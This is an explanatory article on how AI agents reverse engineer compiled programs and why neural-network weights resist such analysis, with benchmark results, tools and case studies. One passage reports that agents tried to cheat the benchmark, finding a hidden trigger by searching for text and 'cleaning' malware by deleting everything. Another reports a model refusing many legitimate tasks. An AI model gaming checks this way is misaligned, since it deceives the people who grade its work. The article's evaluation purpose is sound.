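# Can AI reverse engineer other AI systems? Recovering function from code and weights, and what it means for security and oversight

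## What is being reverse engineered, and what counts as success

Reverse engineering means working out how something works by examining it, without its designers' plans. Mechanics do it to engines, and security analysts do it to programs whose makers keep the source code private. They usually take the object apart, guess what each part does, and then test the guesses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) applies the same steps to neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI. Another AI can now do some of this work. How well it does depends on which part of the system people want to understand and what they count as success.

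### The parts of an AI system

A chatbot is a good deal more than a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of general-purpose AI, explains the difference with OpenAI's products. GPT-5 is a model, which processes text, images and audio. ChatGPT is a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. Someone who sets out to reverse engineer such a system could aim at any of these:

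- the client program, meaning the app or command-line tool on the user's own machine, which anyone who installs it can take apart;
- the server and agent software, which passes text to the model, runs tools such as a web search on the model's instructions, and applies safety checks;
- the system prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language that the operator places ahead of the user's text;
- the weights, the numbers, set by training, that determine what the neural network computes;
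- the training data, the mass of examples from which the developer produced the weights.

The software around a model can be tiny or huge. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agent programs, most of them coding agents, which let a model edit files and run commands. It calls everything except the model the "harness". Mini-SWE-Agent, a research project, has a harness of about 100 lines, while OpenAI's Codex has about 1.1 million. Yet their reported scores in spring 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, were similar. Mini-SWE-Agent scored above 74% and Codex 69.1%, with different models inside. Most of the extra code in the big products goes on safety, recovery from errors, user interfaces and add-ons, while the core stays small. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) prints the whole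 central loop of a prototype in 18 lines. The loop sends the model the system prompt, the task and a record of the steps so far, runs whichever tool the reply names, and repeats until the reply is "finish".

### Code that people write, and weights that nobody writes

People write source code with names, comments and structure. A compiler turns it into a binary, the machine-code file that the computer runs. The processor doesn't need comments or most names, so the compiler drops them. Loops and if-statements become jumps from one address to another. To make the program faster, the compiler may also paste a short function into every place that calls it, or write out a loop's steps one after another. Many developers also strip the binary, which doesn't change how the program runs. *SK2Decompile* (2025) explains that stripping removes the table of function and variable names, along with the debugging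 information that links machine code to lines of source.

A decompiler turns a binary back into readable code with similar behaviour. It cannot just run the compiler backwards, because many different source texts can produce the same binary. *SoK* (2026), a review of source code recovery with language models, concludes that the practical goal is readable code that does the same thing. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (2026) also reports that decompilers do not generally recover the unique original. They rebuild a higher-level version from the information the compiler left in the binary.

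In training, by contrast, the developer chooses an architecture, which is the pattern of layers and connections, and feeds the network examples. Whenever the output is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strength of the connections. After billions or trillions of examples, the developer keeps the resulting numbers, called weights. Nobody picked any of them. Sharkey and colleagues write that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei quotes Chris Olah, a fellow founder of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that these systems are "grown more than they are built". Nobody ever had an explanation of the weights like the one a compiler discards.

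The code that runs a trained network is short and generic. *A ChatGPT clone, in 3000 bytes of C, backed by GPT-2* (Carlini, 2023) fits the code needed to run GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, into about 3,000 characters. About 600 of them implement the transformer, the network design that most leading models use. The weights are in a separate file, as one flat list of numbers, and the same program can run a larger GPT-2 if given that model's file. *microgpt* (Karpathy, 2026) puts the code for both training and running a model in a single short Python file, where Karpathy comments that "Everything else is just efficiency."

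"Reading an AI's code" can mean two different tasks. One is ordinary software analysis, which can recover the client, the agent loop and the safety checks. The other is making sense of the weights, which determine most of the behaviour. Success at either does little for the other. For example, a person who studies every line of Carlini's program will learn in what order GPT-2 multiplies its matrices, but nothing about what GPT-2 will write in response to a prompt. In March 2026 the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began to circulate. Programmers soon rebuilt its design in Python and Rust, and Barbaste and colleagues used the same snapshot for their study. They all had only the harness, which by definition leaves out the model.

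The word "most" in "most of the behaviour" matters because the surrounding software also changes what a system does. For example, a filter can block a harmful request before the model receives it. Barbaste and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Lin and others started with a single-tool harness and let software improve it automatically. The improved harness reached 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The gain came from better tools, connecting code and long-term memory, while changes to the system prompt alone did not produce it.

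### Black-box and white-box access

Black-box access to a model lets someone only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access lets them inspect and alter the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers a network produces while it processes an input. How the developer releases the model usually determines which kind of access outsiders get. If a company offers its model only through an online interface, outsiders have black-box access. If it publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware has white-box access. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and Willison (2026) put the download at 1.56 terabytes.

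The distinction also applies to ordinary software. An analyst can inspect a binary on their own machine, even if it is hard to read, but a program on someone else's server is a black box.

### Four meanings of success

The least demanding form of success is holding a copy. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3 can run and modify it without knowing how it works, and so could a thief who stole a model's weights. For an owner worried about theft, the loss of a copy may be the entire damage.

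Reproducing the behaviour means building something that responds as the original does. The strict standard is behavioural equivalence, meaning the same output for every input, but in practice people settle for passing tests. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 200 programs that they could run but not read, along with the user documentation, and had them write replacements in any programming language. The researchers then ran 248,853 hidden tests. None of the nine models, all from May 2026 or earlier, passed every test for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. Those scores are now dated, but passing every test would still not prove equivalence, because a finite set of tests covers less than the program's full behaviour, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. A replacement could also pass every test while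 sharing no code with the original. The agents' programs did look quite different from the human-written ones, with longer functions and often a single large file.

Explaining the mechanism means saying which internal parts compute what, and how they combine. Sharkey and colleagues propose a practical test of whether an explanation succeeds. It must let someone predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other useful end, such as controlling the network. Correct outputs are weak evidence about mechanism. They cite image models that recognise elephants more by the texture of the hide than by shape, and fish by the fingers of the person holding them. Such a model may label holiday photos of fish correctly but fail on fish in an aquarium, where nobody is holding them.

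The last meaning is recovering the designers' original text or intent. A compiled program was written as source code, even if the binary doesn't uniquely determine it. Nobody wrote the mechanism in a set of weights, so the nearest equivalent to source code is the material that produced them. The Open Source Initiative takes this view in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. Under that definition, weights alone are not enough, because people also need the code for training and running a system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, in order to modify it. Intent is even harder to recover, since a developer may have wanted a model to refuse some request and failed to train it to.

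None of the four guarantees another. A person can learn the intent behind a system from a published design document without having a copy of the system or an explanation of its mechanism, and can imitate a system perfectly without ever seeing its weights.

### A network small enough to read

Two neurons are enough to show all this. Each neuron multiplies the input x by a weight and then applies the function max(0, z), known as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Give neuron A the weight 1 and neuron B the weight −1. The second layer multiplies each result by 1 and adds them up:

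y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

For an input of 3, A gives 3, B gives 0, and the output is 3. For −5, A gives 0, B gives 5, and the output is 5. The network computes the absolute value of its input. It has only four weights, 1 and −1 in the first layer and 1 and 1 in the second.

Anyone with those four numbers and a line of generic code has a copy, and could run it without realizing that it computes an absolute value.

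Reproducing the behaviour takes only black-box access. Someone sends in 3 and −5, gets back 3 and 5, and writes a program that drops minus signs. The program has no neurons, but it matches the network perfectly. Its author can't be sure of that without knowing what is inside the box, because the system might do something else above a million, and no finite list of queries would rule that out. But if the author knows from the generic code that the box contains a ReLU network of this form, with no constants added anywhere, two queries are enough to prove the match. The graph of such a network is one straight line from zero to the right and another from zero to the left, so one positive query and one negative query determine the function everywhere.

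A handles positive inputs, B handles negative inputs with the sign reversed, and the two are never active together. From this mechanism, we can predict that if we delete B, the network will return 0 for every negative input and stay correct for the positive ones. We could not have predicted this from the minus-dropping program. Someone with white-box access can test the prediction.

Nobody can recover the intent from the numbers 1, −1, 1 and 1 alone. A person may have typed them in, or they may have come from training. Their purpose may have been to measure the size of a thermostat's error or the distance between two points on a line.

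Nor are those the only four numbers that work. List B before A, and the first layer reads −1, 1 instead of 1, −1, with no effect on the sum. Or double the first-layer weights and halve the second:

½ · max(0, 2x) + ½ · max(0, −2x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

This holds because max(0, 2x) is twice max(0, x). Any positive factor works as well as 2, and A and B can each have their own, so infinitely many sets of weights compute the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues such changes across common designs. Neurons in a layer can be reordered whenever they share the same function. Rescaling by any positive factor works for ReLU, but the S-shaped tanh function allows only a flip of sign. Transformers allow even more changes. In attention, the step that relates the words of a text to one another, one block of weights can be transformed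 by any invertible matrix, as long as another block undoes the change.

Black-box queries can therefore never show which of these equivalent sets the owner actually has. At best, they can recover the weights up to reordering and rescaling. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) cites a proof by Rolnick and Kording that this is possible under certain conditions. One can check it by hand for the absolute-value network. The output has to rise as the input moves away from zero in either direction, so one neuron needs a positive weight and the other a negative one, leaving only the order and scale free.

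### Why reading by eye fails on a large model

*Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters in 93 layers. At one number a second, a person would need nearly 89,000 years to read them. Many different sets of weights also compute the same function. According to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026), a layer of d ReLU neurons has d! possible orders (d × (d − 1) × … × 1) and d free scaling factors. Two neurons have 2 orders, ten have about 3.6 million, and a hundred have a number of orders that is 158 digits long. An analyst can therefore learn almost nothing about a weight's role from its position in the file or its size alone.

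A computer could handle the length. The bigger problem is that, unlike A and B, most neurons in large networks have more than one job. Sharkey and colleagues report that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, as do attention heads, the transformer's other obvious units. Some representations may also stretch across several layers. Amodei recalls that when Anthropic's researchers first looked inside language models, a few neurons made immediate sense, but the vast majority were an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. His explanation is that mixing lets a network express more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers have therefore had to look for other units, called features and circuits, and they need software to find them.

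Which parameters matter can also change from one token (a word or piece of a word) to the next. Most of Kimi K3's layers have 896 sub-networks called experts, but each token passes through only 16 chosen for it and two that every token shares. The model uses about 104 billion parameters for any one token.

The absolute-value network computes a familiar function, so a reader could confirm that its weights matched a known formula. Nobody has a formula for writing a decent letter of complaint, so a person who found the part of Kimi K3 that does this could check it only against the letters the model writes.

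## Recovering what a compiled program does

A compiled program is much easier to read than a set of weights, because its programmers divided it into functions that each do a particular job, and most of that structure survives compilation. AI agents now use the same tools as human analysts, who were reverse engineering compiled programs for decades before language models existed. The best agents can work out what an unfamiliar program of moderate size does, even when its developers have deliberately protected it against analysis.

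### From bytes to readable code

Suppose a library charges 10 pence for each day a book is late, and a flat £5 once the book is more than 30 days late. The source code of its computer system might contain this function:

```
int late_fee(int days) {
    if (days > 30) return 500;
    return days * 10;
}
```

For an ordinary PC processor, a compiler could turn it into 16 bytes:

```
8d 04 bf 01 c0 83 ff 1e 7e 05 b8 f4 01 00 00 c3
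```

A disassembler translates the bytes into the processor's instructions, one by one. It produces the left-hand column below, and the notes on the right explain each line.

```
lea  eax, [rdi+rdi*4]     take five times the input
add  eax, eax             double it, which makes ten times
cmp  edi, 30              compare the input with 30
jle  end                  if it is 30 or less, skip a line
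mov  eax, 500             replace the result with 500
end: ret                  hand back the result
```

There is no multiplication by 10 any more, because the compiler found cheaper steps with the same effect. A decompiler looks for such patterns, works out where the branches lead, and writes something like C:

```
int FUN_00401000(int param_1) {
    int iVar1 = param_1 * 10;
    if (30 < param_1) iVar1 = 500;
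    return iVar1;
}
```

The decompiler did well here. It recovered the multiplication, and its code does what the original did, although the layout is different. But it had to name the function after its address in memory, and nothing in the code refers to books, days or pence. That hardly matters for one function, but in a program with thousands, most of an analyst's work is finding out what each one is for.

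### How an agent works through a binary

The answer is usually elsewhere in the program. If the code calling this function subtracts one time in seconds from another and divides by 86,400, the number of seconds in a day, then param_1 is a number of days. If another function prints the result after the word "Overdue", this function probably calculates a fine. An agent can run it with 30 and 31 and see whether it returns 300 and 500. A match confirms the arithmetic, but not that the program is about late books. The agent then renames the function late_fee, which makes each of its callers a little easier to read, and moves on to one of them.

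*Kong*, an open-source tool, automates this routine. It sorts the functions by priority, maps the calls between them, and has a language model suggest names and data types using the surrounding calls as context. It then saves the suggestions in the project file of Ghidra, a free reverse-engineering program from the US National Security Agency, so later steps can build on earlier ones. Agents can also use a debugger, which pauses a running program and shows the values in its memory. This often answers questions that would take a long time to resolve by reading the code alone.

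Another approach is to train a model to translate machine code straight into C. The model learns from functions collected in both forms, and one such collection, Decompile-Bench, has millions of pairs. Such a translator is fast and can do well on a sorting routine that appears in thousands of programs. Given only the 16 bytes above, however, it would have to guess at late_fee, because the evidence is in other functions. An agent can look for that evidence and run the program to check a guess. The agent could also use a translator as a tool.

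Translating a compiled program and understanding it call for different tests. Researchers usually grade translators by how well they restore names, types or source text. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* that someone can understand a program without recovering any of these. In their test, SRE-Bench, an agent must complete a task that requires understanding the program.

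### Why the programs had to be new

A language model may recognise a well-known open-source program from its training and recall the design instead of working it out. An analyst who opens a new piece of malware does not know what it is, and even a rough idea of a program's purpose makes it much easier to know what to look for. ProgramBench (Yang and colleagues), which tests whether agents can rebuild programs, used well-known ones such as SQLite and FFmpeg and supplied their documentation. This is fine for testing rebuilding, but makes the benchmark a weaker test of whether agents can understand an unknown program.

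Spence and colleagues measured how much this matters by giving two models the same task on three file compressors, each in eight unprotected builds. The first was a new program of about 1,100 lines. The second was a gzip-type compressor already in public use, with about 200 lines changed. The third was a full-sized program the researchers wrote from scratch.

GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.5, both from OpenAI, solved every build of the small new program and the altered public one. On the altered public program, Sol took ten minutes and $2.19 per build, and GPT-5.5 did about as well for $2.78. On the new full-sized program, Sol solved seven of eight builds, at $31.45 and 95 minutes each, and GPT-5.5 solved three. So small programs are easy even when new, and large ones can be easy if most of the code is public. A test that used only those kinds of program would have shown no difference between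 these models.

This is why building the benchmark took reverse engineers with an average of six years' experience over 5,000 hours for just 19 programs in C, C++, Rust and Go. The programs average 16,900 lines. The team has not published them, so anyone else who wants a model tested has to ask the team to run it. The paper has authors at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and universities, so some of them work for companies whose models the benchmark ranks.

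### The tasks

The programs are of five kinds, and each kind sets a different job:

- **Network protocols.** The agent gets one side of a private, encrypted protocol and a few partial recordings of traffic. It must write a program that can talk to a live server, within 64 messages.
- **File formats.** The agent gets a compressor without its decompressor, and must write the missing half so that it restores six archives exactly. Some of the archives are damaged.
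- **Games.** The agent gets a 20-floor dungeon game and the player's manual, and must set off six hidden events that never happen in ordinary play. The game gives no sign when one occurs.
- **Malware.** The agent gets a harmless imitation of malicious software and must write a tool that removes all its effects without damaging the user's own files.
- **Firmware.** The agent must gain control, step by step, of an imaginary locked-down chip that it can reach only through an emulator.

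Sixteen of the 19 programs have eight ordinary builds, with and without compiler optimisation, function names and bundled libraries, and eight more with layers of protection. The other three programs, which are firmware, have two builds each. That makes 262 binaries with six tasks each, or 1,572 tasks in total. Grading is automatic, and an agent fully solves a binary only if it passes all six tasks.

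While building the tests, the researchers also had agents look for ways to cheat. In an early version of one program, the name of a hidden event was still in the binary as readable text, so an agent found the trigger by searching for it, without analysing anything. Other agents tried to clean up the malware by deleting everything. The team removed the first shortcut and added harmless files to defeat the second.

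### What the public models could do

In the main comparison, eight models each ran in the same very small harness, mini-SWE-agent, with up to 500 steps and six hours per binary. The AI companies' usual misuse safeguards stayed on.

| Model | Binaries with a gradable result | Fully solved | Mean score out of 6 | Cost per binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 149 (82.3%) | 5.55 | $13.50 |
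| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 80 (31.5%) | 3.69 | $42.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 60 (26.9%) | 2.58 | $34.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 32 (12.5%) | 1.91 | $23.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 10 (3.8%) | 1.02 | $17.80 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 262 | 2 (0.8%) | 0.85 | $0.50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 218 | 2 (0.9%) | 0.45 | $13.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 262 | 0 | 0.21 | $26.60 |

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's successor to Sol, solved 57% of the 262 binaries, against 31% for Sol and 23% for Fable 5.1. It took 18 minutes per binary on average, against 88 for Sol. Astra often refused to continue, saying the work looked like a cyberattack, and only 181 binaries produced a result. It solved 82.3% of those.

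The refusals were also very uneven. Astra has no gradable result for any of the 64 game binaries or the firmware. The games were its weakest area when it ran without safeguards, so the 82.3% leaves out the hardest part of the test. For an analyst with an ordinary account, refusals may be a bigger obstacle than lack of skill.

Every agent had the same professional tools, including Ghidra and a debugger, so differences in tools do not explain the gaps between models. Vals AI, a company that tests models, took part in the study, and its leaderboard, *SRE Bench*, notes that nearly all runs used disassembly and decompilation, whatever their score. Spending more on a binary did not produce better results either. Many of the most expensive runs were on protected programs that the agent never cracked.

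### Names, compilers and protection

Compiler optimisation makes a program much harder for people to follow, but it had almost no effect on the four strongest models' performance. Bundling libraries into the binary, which hides the program's own functions among many others, also had almost no effect.

Removing function names from the binaries lowered scores, mostly for the weaker models. The four weakest lost 50–71% of their score on the stripped binaries, while Sol, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 lost 10–15%. Astra's score changed by only 0.03 points. Spence and colleagues infer that weaker models depend on names to understand a program.

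Protection adds code that hides the rest of the program. For example, the protected builds keep the program encrypted in memory until it runs and check whether a debugger is attached. To isolate the effect, the researchers compared protected builds with unprotected ones that the compiler had otherwise treated the same way. Sol's mean score fell from 4.69 to 2.50 out of 6. Fable 5.1's fell from 5.33, second only to Astra's, to 0.32, while Astra's fell by 0.10.

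Those averages cover only gradable runs, so Astra's figures again leave out the games. The runs without safeguards did include protected games, and in those runs too Astra fully solved 83% to 91% of attempts under each of the eight protection schemes, compared with 89% on unprotected programs.

### Without safeguards or budget limits

For the second evaluation, the researchers switched off the safeguards and removed the budget limits. OpenAI's models ran in Codex and Anthropic's in Claude Code. The whole exercise took 16,768 attempts, and the researchers estimated that it cost about $566,000.

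At the highest effort setting, each model made four attempts at every binary. Pass@1 is the share of attempts that fully solved a binary, and pass@4 is the share of binaries that at least one of the four attempts solved. The four right-hand columns below give pass@1 by type of program, averaged over the programming languages.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | Protocols | File formats | Games | Malware |
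|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% | 94.5% | 99.6% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 98.1% | 89.8% | 99.6% | 53.5% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 68.7% | 94.1% | 93.8% | 12.5% | 20.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 53.9% | 61.8% | 98.4% | 99.6% | 5.1% | 8.2% |

Mythos 5.1's overall score of 54% combines nearly perfect results on two types of program with very poor results on the other two, games and malware. Sol's results followed a similar pattern, so Astra's improvement over Sol came almost entirely from games and malware.

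One likely reason for the split is that some tasks give the agent feedback. An agent that has written a decompressor can recompress the restored files and compare the result with the original archive. An agent learning a protocol can see how the server replies. The dungeon game gives no sign of whether the agent has found a hidden event, so the agent has to reconstruct the logic from the code and rely on its own reading.

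Some of the malware failures also came from misjudging what the grader required. The cleanup tool earns a point only if it completely removes one kind of infection, stops it from coming back and leaves harmless files alone. Adding one sentence to the instructions to explain this raised Opus 5.5's overall score from 76.3% to 82.1%, the figure used in the table. The same sentence barely helped Mythos 5.1, which rose from 53.3% to 53.9%.

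Sol solved far more binaries when it thought more, rising from 5.8% per attempt at medium effort to 55.8% at maximum. Astra reached 72.2% at medium effort while writing about a seventh as much text as Sol did at maximum. Scores on this benchmark are therefore hard to interpret without the models' settings.

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, can easily mislead readers because it lists Astra's 88.0% in the same row as 12.5% for Claude Opus 5. The 12.5% matches Opus 5's result in the public comparison, which used safeguards, a small harness and a step limit, whereas Astra's figure comes from runs without those restrictions. Astra still did far better than Opus 5 under the public conditions, but the gap in the announcement reflects differences in both the models and the tests. Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, came within six points of Astra when both ran without the restrictions.

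### Choosing among the attempts

Astra's 99.2% means that at least one of its four answers was almost always correct. The score doesn't measure whether anyone could tell which one. The benchmark checks them with a private grader that has the correct answers, which an analyst examining a new piece of malware would not have.

Of Astra's 1,048 attempts, 126 fell short of full credit. All four attempts succeeded on 191 binaries, and none did on two. Results were mixed on the other 69. On 33 of those, three attempts were right, so an analyst could have relied on a majority vote if the correct answers were recognisably alike. On 23, two attempts were right. On the remaining 13, only one was right, and a majority vote might well have rejected it.

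Spence and colleagues did not test any way of choosing among the agent's four answers. They suggest having the agent pick one before the grader sees them. I think this simple experiment would be at least as useful as testing a harder set of programs. Until someone runs it, 88.0% is the better estimate of what a user would get from Astra, and it applies only to a user working without safeguards or a budget limit.

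### How far the benchmark reaches

The 262 binaries are variants of 19 programs, which are not fully independent of each other. No two programs share source code, but the paper describes the four games as versions of one game, written in different languages and behaving identically. It describes the protocol and firmware programs as language versions too. This gives agents no unfair advantage, because they start each version with no memory of the others, but the results rest on a handful of designs. A sixth kind of program might get quite different scores, since scores also differed between the games and the protocols.

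Size is the other limit. The largest program has 29,346 lines, while big commercial products have hundreds of thousands or millions. Difficulty may grow faster than length because functions interact. The compressor experiment showed a large jump in cost between 1,100 lines and full size. But someone studying a large product often wants to understand one feature and can ignore the rest.

The paper also gives no scores for human analysts on the same binaries, so its results can rank the models but can't show whether Astra is better than a good professional or merely faster.

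### Commercial software and real malware

*AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (Zorz, 2026) provides some evidence from real products. It reports that Intezer, a security company, had AI agents rebuild the source code of three programs using only the shipped programs and the vendors' documentation.

Intezer rated a sample of TinyTurla-NG, a backdoor that gives attackers remote access to a computer, as the hardest of the three. Codex ran the project with GPT-5.6 Sol and made the engineering decisions, while Kimi K3 had three supporting roles. They wrote about 3,100 lines of code. Once compiled, the new version had 1,072 functions, compared with 1,041 in the original, and was less than 2% larger. BinDiff, a standard comparison tool, rated the two as 92.8% similar. Intezer's researchers call that score "a statement about shape", and they checked behaviour separately,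 function by function.

The second target was Slack, the workplace messaging app. Its client contains over 500,000 functions, but most belong to publicly available libraries, which Claude identified. The job was also easier because the client is in JavaScript. The vendor had minified the code, shortening names and removing spaces, but there was no machine code to decode. The rebuilt client worked well enough for the team to add automatic text completion, using a small AI model on the user's machine.

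Slack's server, by contrast, runs on the company's own computers, so nobody outside can download it. The agents watched the traffic between the real app and the server, read the documentation and wrote a replacement that the client could connect to. This let them imitate the behaviour they saw, but not recover the server's code. Outsiders face the same limit with the parts of a chatbot that stay on its developer's servers.

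The reconstruction of the third program, Apple's Finder, still has gaps, for example in handling files that exist only online. Intezer has not published how much any of the three projects cost or how long they took. The projects prove that such reconstructions are possible, but a company would need those numbers to estimate how likely its own product is to be rebuilt.

Recreating a compiled program with AI can take a very large amount of computing. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a hobby project in which AI agents used more than 500 billion tokens over three months of part-time work, aiming for an accurate and complete recreation of a well-known first-person shooter. Heumann doesn't name the game, but Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies it as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, from 2009, and reports that 83% of the functions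 now match the original byte for byte. That is a demanding standard, since code with the same behaviour can easily compile to different bytes.

Other hobbyists had liked the work because it was difficult. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that one group of game decompilers closed in October 2026 because AI had made the work too easy.

Reverse engineering is often a first step towards finding security flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the model's hacking abilities, describes one such case. Astra reverse engineered a component of the system software on an up-to-date mobile device and found a flaw that let an app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them. SRE-Bench deliberately leaves out the search for flaws, so its scores cover only reverse engineering.

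### Tools that anyone can download

This work no longer requires a laboratory. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has released *OGhidra 3*, which connects Ghidra to a language model so that analysts can ask questions about a binary in ordinary language. The model can run on the analyst's own machine, so a confidential program never has to leave it.

The most popular tool, Reverse Engineer Anything (REA), links coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex to Ghidra and two commercial alternatives, Hopper and IDA. InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026) reported that REA had more than 200,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in October 2026. By late November it had about 446,000. Stars are bookmarks, so these figures measure curiosity better than use.

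The developer morluto pitches *REA* to people who see a feature in someone else's app and want it in their own. The agent asks a question about the program, and REA returns the relevant code, the evidence, and whatever remains unknown. The published examples are small, but one was checked unusually well. An agent reconstructed a function from the old game *DX-Ball* that decides whether a sound comes from the left or the right speaker. The new version matched the original on 3,205 test cases and compiled to the same 63 bytes.

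REA can also open published AI model files. It returns decompiled methods for an Android app and readable code for an ordinary binary, but for a model it returns the file's header information, such as the names and sizes of the blocks of weights. It has no decompiler for the weights.

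## Telling a correct reconstruction from a plausible one

Few reconstructions can be checked as well as the *DX-Ball* sound function, which compiled to the same 63 bytes as the original. Usually an analyst must decide how far to trust recovered code that looks right. Language models have made that harder because their code usually looks finished whether or not it is correct, while an ordinary decompiler produces ugly code and leaves obvious gaps where its analysis failed.

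### Four standards

Recovered code can meet four standards, each harder than the one before. It can read well, compile, pass tests, or be behaviourally equivalent to the original, matching it on every input. The library's late_fee function shows how code can meet one standard and fail the next. Suppose a model recovers it like this:

```
Pence late_fee(Loan *loan) {
    if (loan->days_overdue > MAX_DAYS) return FLAT_FEE;
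    return loan->days_overdue * DAILY_FEE;
}
```

This reads better than the original, but it won't compile. The model has made up a Loan record and several other names without defining any of them. Another attempt does compile:

```
int late_fee(int days) {
    if (days > 30) return 5;
    return days * 10;
}
```

The reconstruction mixes up pounds and pence, so a single test with a book 31 days late will reveal the error. Changing the return value to 500 and the condition to `days >= 30` produces a version that passes tests for 1, 10, 29, 31 and 100 days. It is wrong only on day 30, when it charges £5 instead of £3.

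The decompiler's own version, with names like FUN_00401000 and param_1, is the hardest to read, but it always calculates the right fee.

*SoK* found that tools often recover a function that compiles by itself but has the wrong signature, meaning the number and types of its inputs and output. If a tool gives late_fee two inputs when the rest of the program supplies only one, the function will compile by itself but not with the rest of the program.

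Researchers have not settled on what to measure either. *SoK* counted 53 different metrics in a little over 20 recent papers, then applied seven of them to existing tools, using 45,000 samples from nine processor architectures. Agent4Decompile, which compiles and runs its own output and repairs what fails, was the best at recovering code that compiled and behaved correctly. SK2Decompile and FidelityGPT beat it mainly on readability and resemblance to the original text. In separate experiments, compiler feedback and larger models improved the recovered code's behaviour, while giving a model extra roles, such as reviewer, improved readability. *SoK* also tested two general-purpose models on programs in languages such as Go, Rust and Fortran, and concluded that language models and ordinary decompilers both do much worse on these than on C.

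### What a million tests can miss

Suppose two programs each take one 32-bit number as input and differ on exactly one value. There are 2³², or 4,294,967,296, possible inputs. The probability that a million distinct random tests will find the difference is

1,000,000 ÷ 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.00023, or about 0.023%.

If a reconstruction differs from the original on only one 32-bit input, an even chance of finding that input takes more than two billion tests. A computer running a million tests a second could try every input in about 72 minutes. With two 32-bit numbers as input, there are 2⁶⁴ combinations, and the same computer would need about 585,000 years.

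A million passes are still good evidence against ordinary mistakes, which tend to affect many inputs. If the two programs disagreed on 13,000 or more of the 4.3 billion values, the tests would have had at least a 95% chance of finding a disagreement.

Passing random tests is almost no evidence against behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden. A programmer can give a login program a back door that opens for one secret password out of 2¹²⁸, and no realistic number of random tests will hit it. Someone who rebuilds the program only by watching how it responds will produce a copy without the back door. The copy will pass all the tests, but that is no reason to think the original is safe.

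One way to choose better inputs is to use a fuzzer, a tool that generates inputs automatically and keeps those that make the program run code it has not run before. When a fuzzer working on late_fee first tries 31, it reaches a new branch, so it keeps that input and tries variations on it. It can even get through a password check that compares one character at a time, because each correct character makes the program run a little further. But if the program applies a cryptographic hash to the password and compares only the result, the fuzzer can't distinguish a nearly correct guess from any other wrong guess.

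The generic code that runs a neural network executes much the same lines for every prompt, so one prompt can cover nearly all of that code while testing almost none of the network's behaviour.

### Cleaner code that does something else

Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, measured how often recovered code only appears to work. They used differential testing, which runs the original and the reconstruction on the same inputs and compares their behavior. For each function, they used a fuzzer to explore the original and collect inputs. They then ran the recovered code on those inputs and compared the return values, the data written to memory, and any crashes or hangs.

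One of their examples, decode6, converts a position number into x and y coordinates in an image. The image is divided into vertical bands six columns wide, though the last can have a different width. SK2Decompile's version compiles and passes all ten tests supplied with the function. But it uses one variable for both the standard width of six and the width of the current band. These can differ only in the last band, which none of the ten tests reaches.

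In an image 16 wide and 8 high, the last band is four columns wide. For position 100, the original returns x = 12 and y = 6. SK2Decompile's version has already replaced the width of six with four everywhere, including where it adds up the widths of the earlier bands, and returns x = 8 and y = −2, a row that doesn't exist. It matched the original on only 70 of the fuzzer's 100 inputs.

Another model, LLM4Decompile, matched on 66%. It had replaced a division with a multiplication that overflows when the numbers are enormous. In the published example, the image is ten billion columns wide. Few users will open such an image, so the 66% doesn't estimate how often the code would fail in practice. An attacker, however, can choose inputs that trigger the overflow.

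The supplied tests missed some of these errors. Across three established benchmarks, 12,133 reconstructions passed every supplied test, but 4.9% of them behaved differently from the original on the fuzzer's inputs. In 77% of these cases, the program produced a different result without crashing. The fuzzer also missed errors. Of the 15,379 reconstructions tested both ways, 1.2% failed a supplied test but matched the original on every input the fuzzer tried.

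The researchers also tested 291 functions from public libraries on GitHub. Some of the models refine the output of Ghidra or Hex-Rays, a commercial decompiler, while others start from the processor's instructions.

| Tool | Compiles | Matches on every input tried |
|---|---|---|
| Hex-Rays alone | 81% | 78% |
| Ghidra alone | 75% | 74% |
| GLM-5.2, refining Hex-Rays | 80% | 71% |
| DeGPT with a Qwen model, refining Ghidra | 74% | 69% |
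| LLM4Decompile, refining Ghidra | 90% | 62% |
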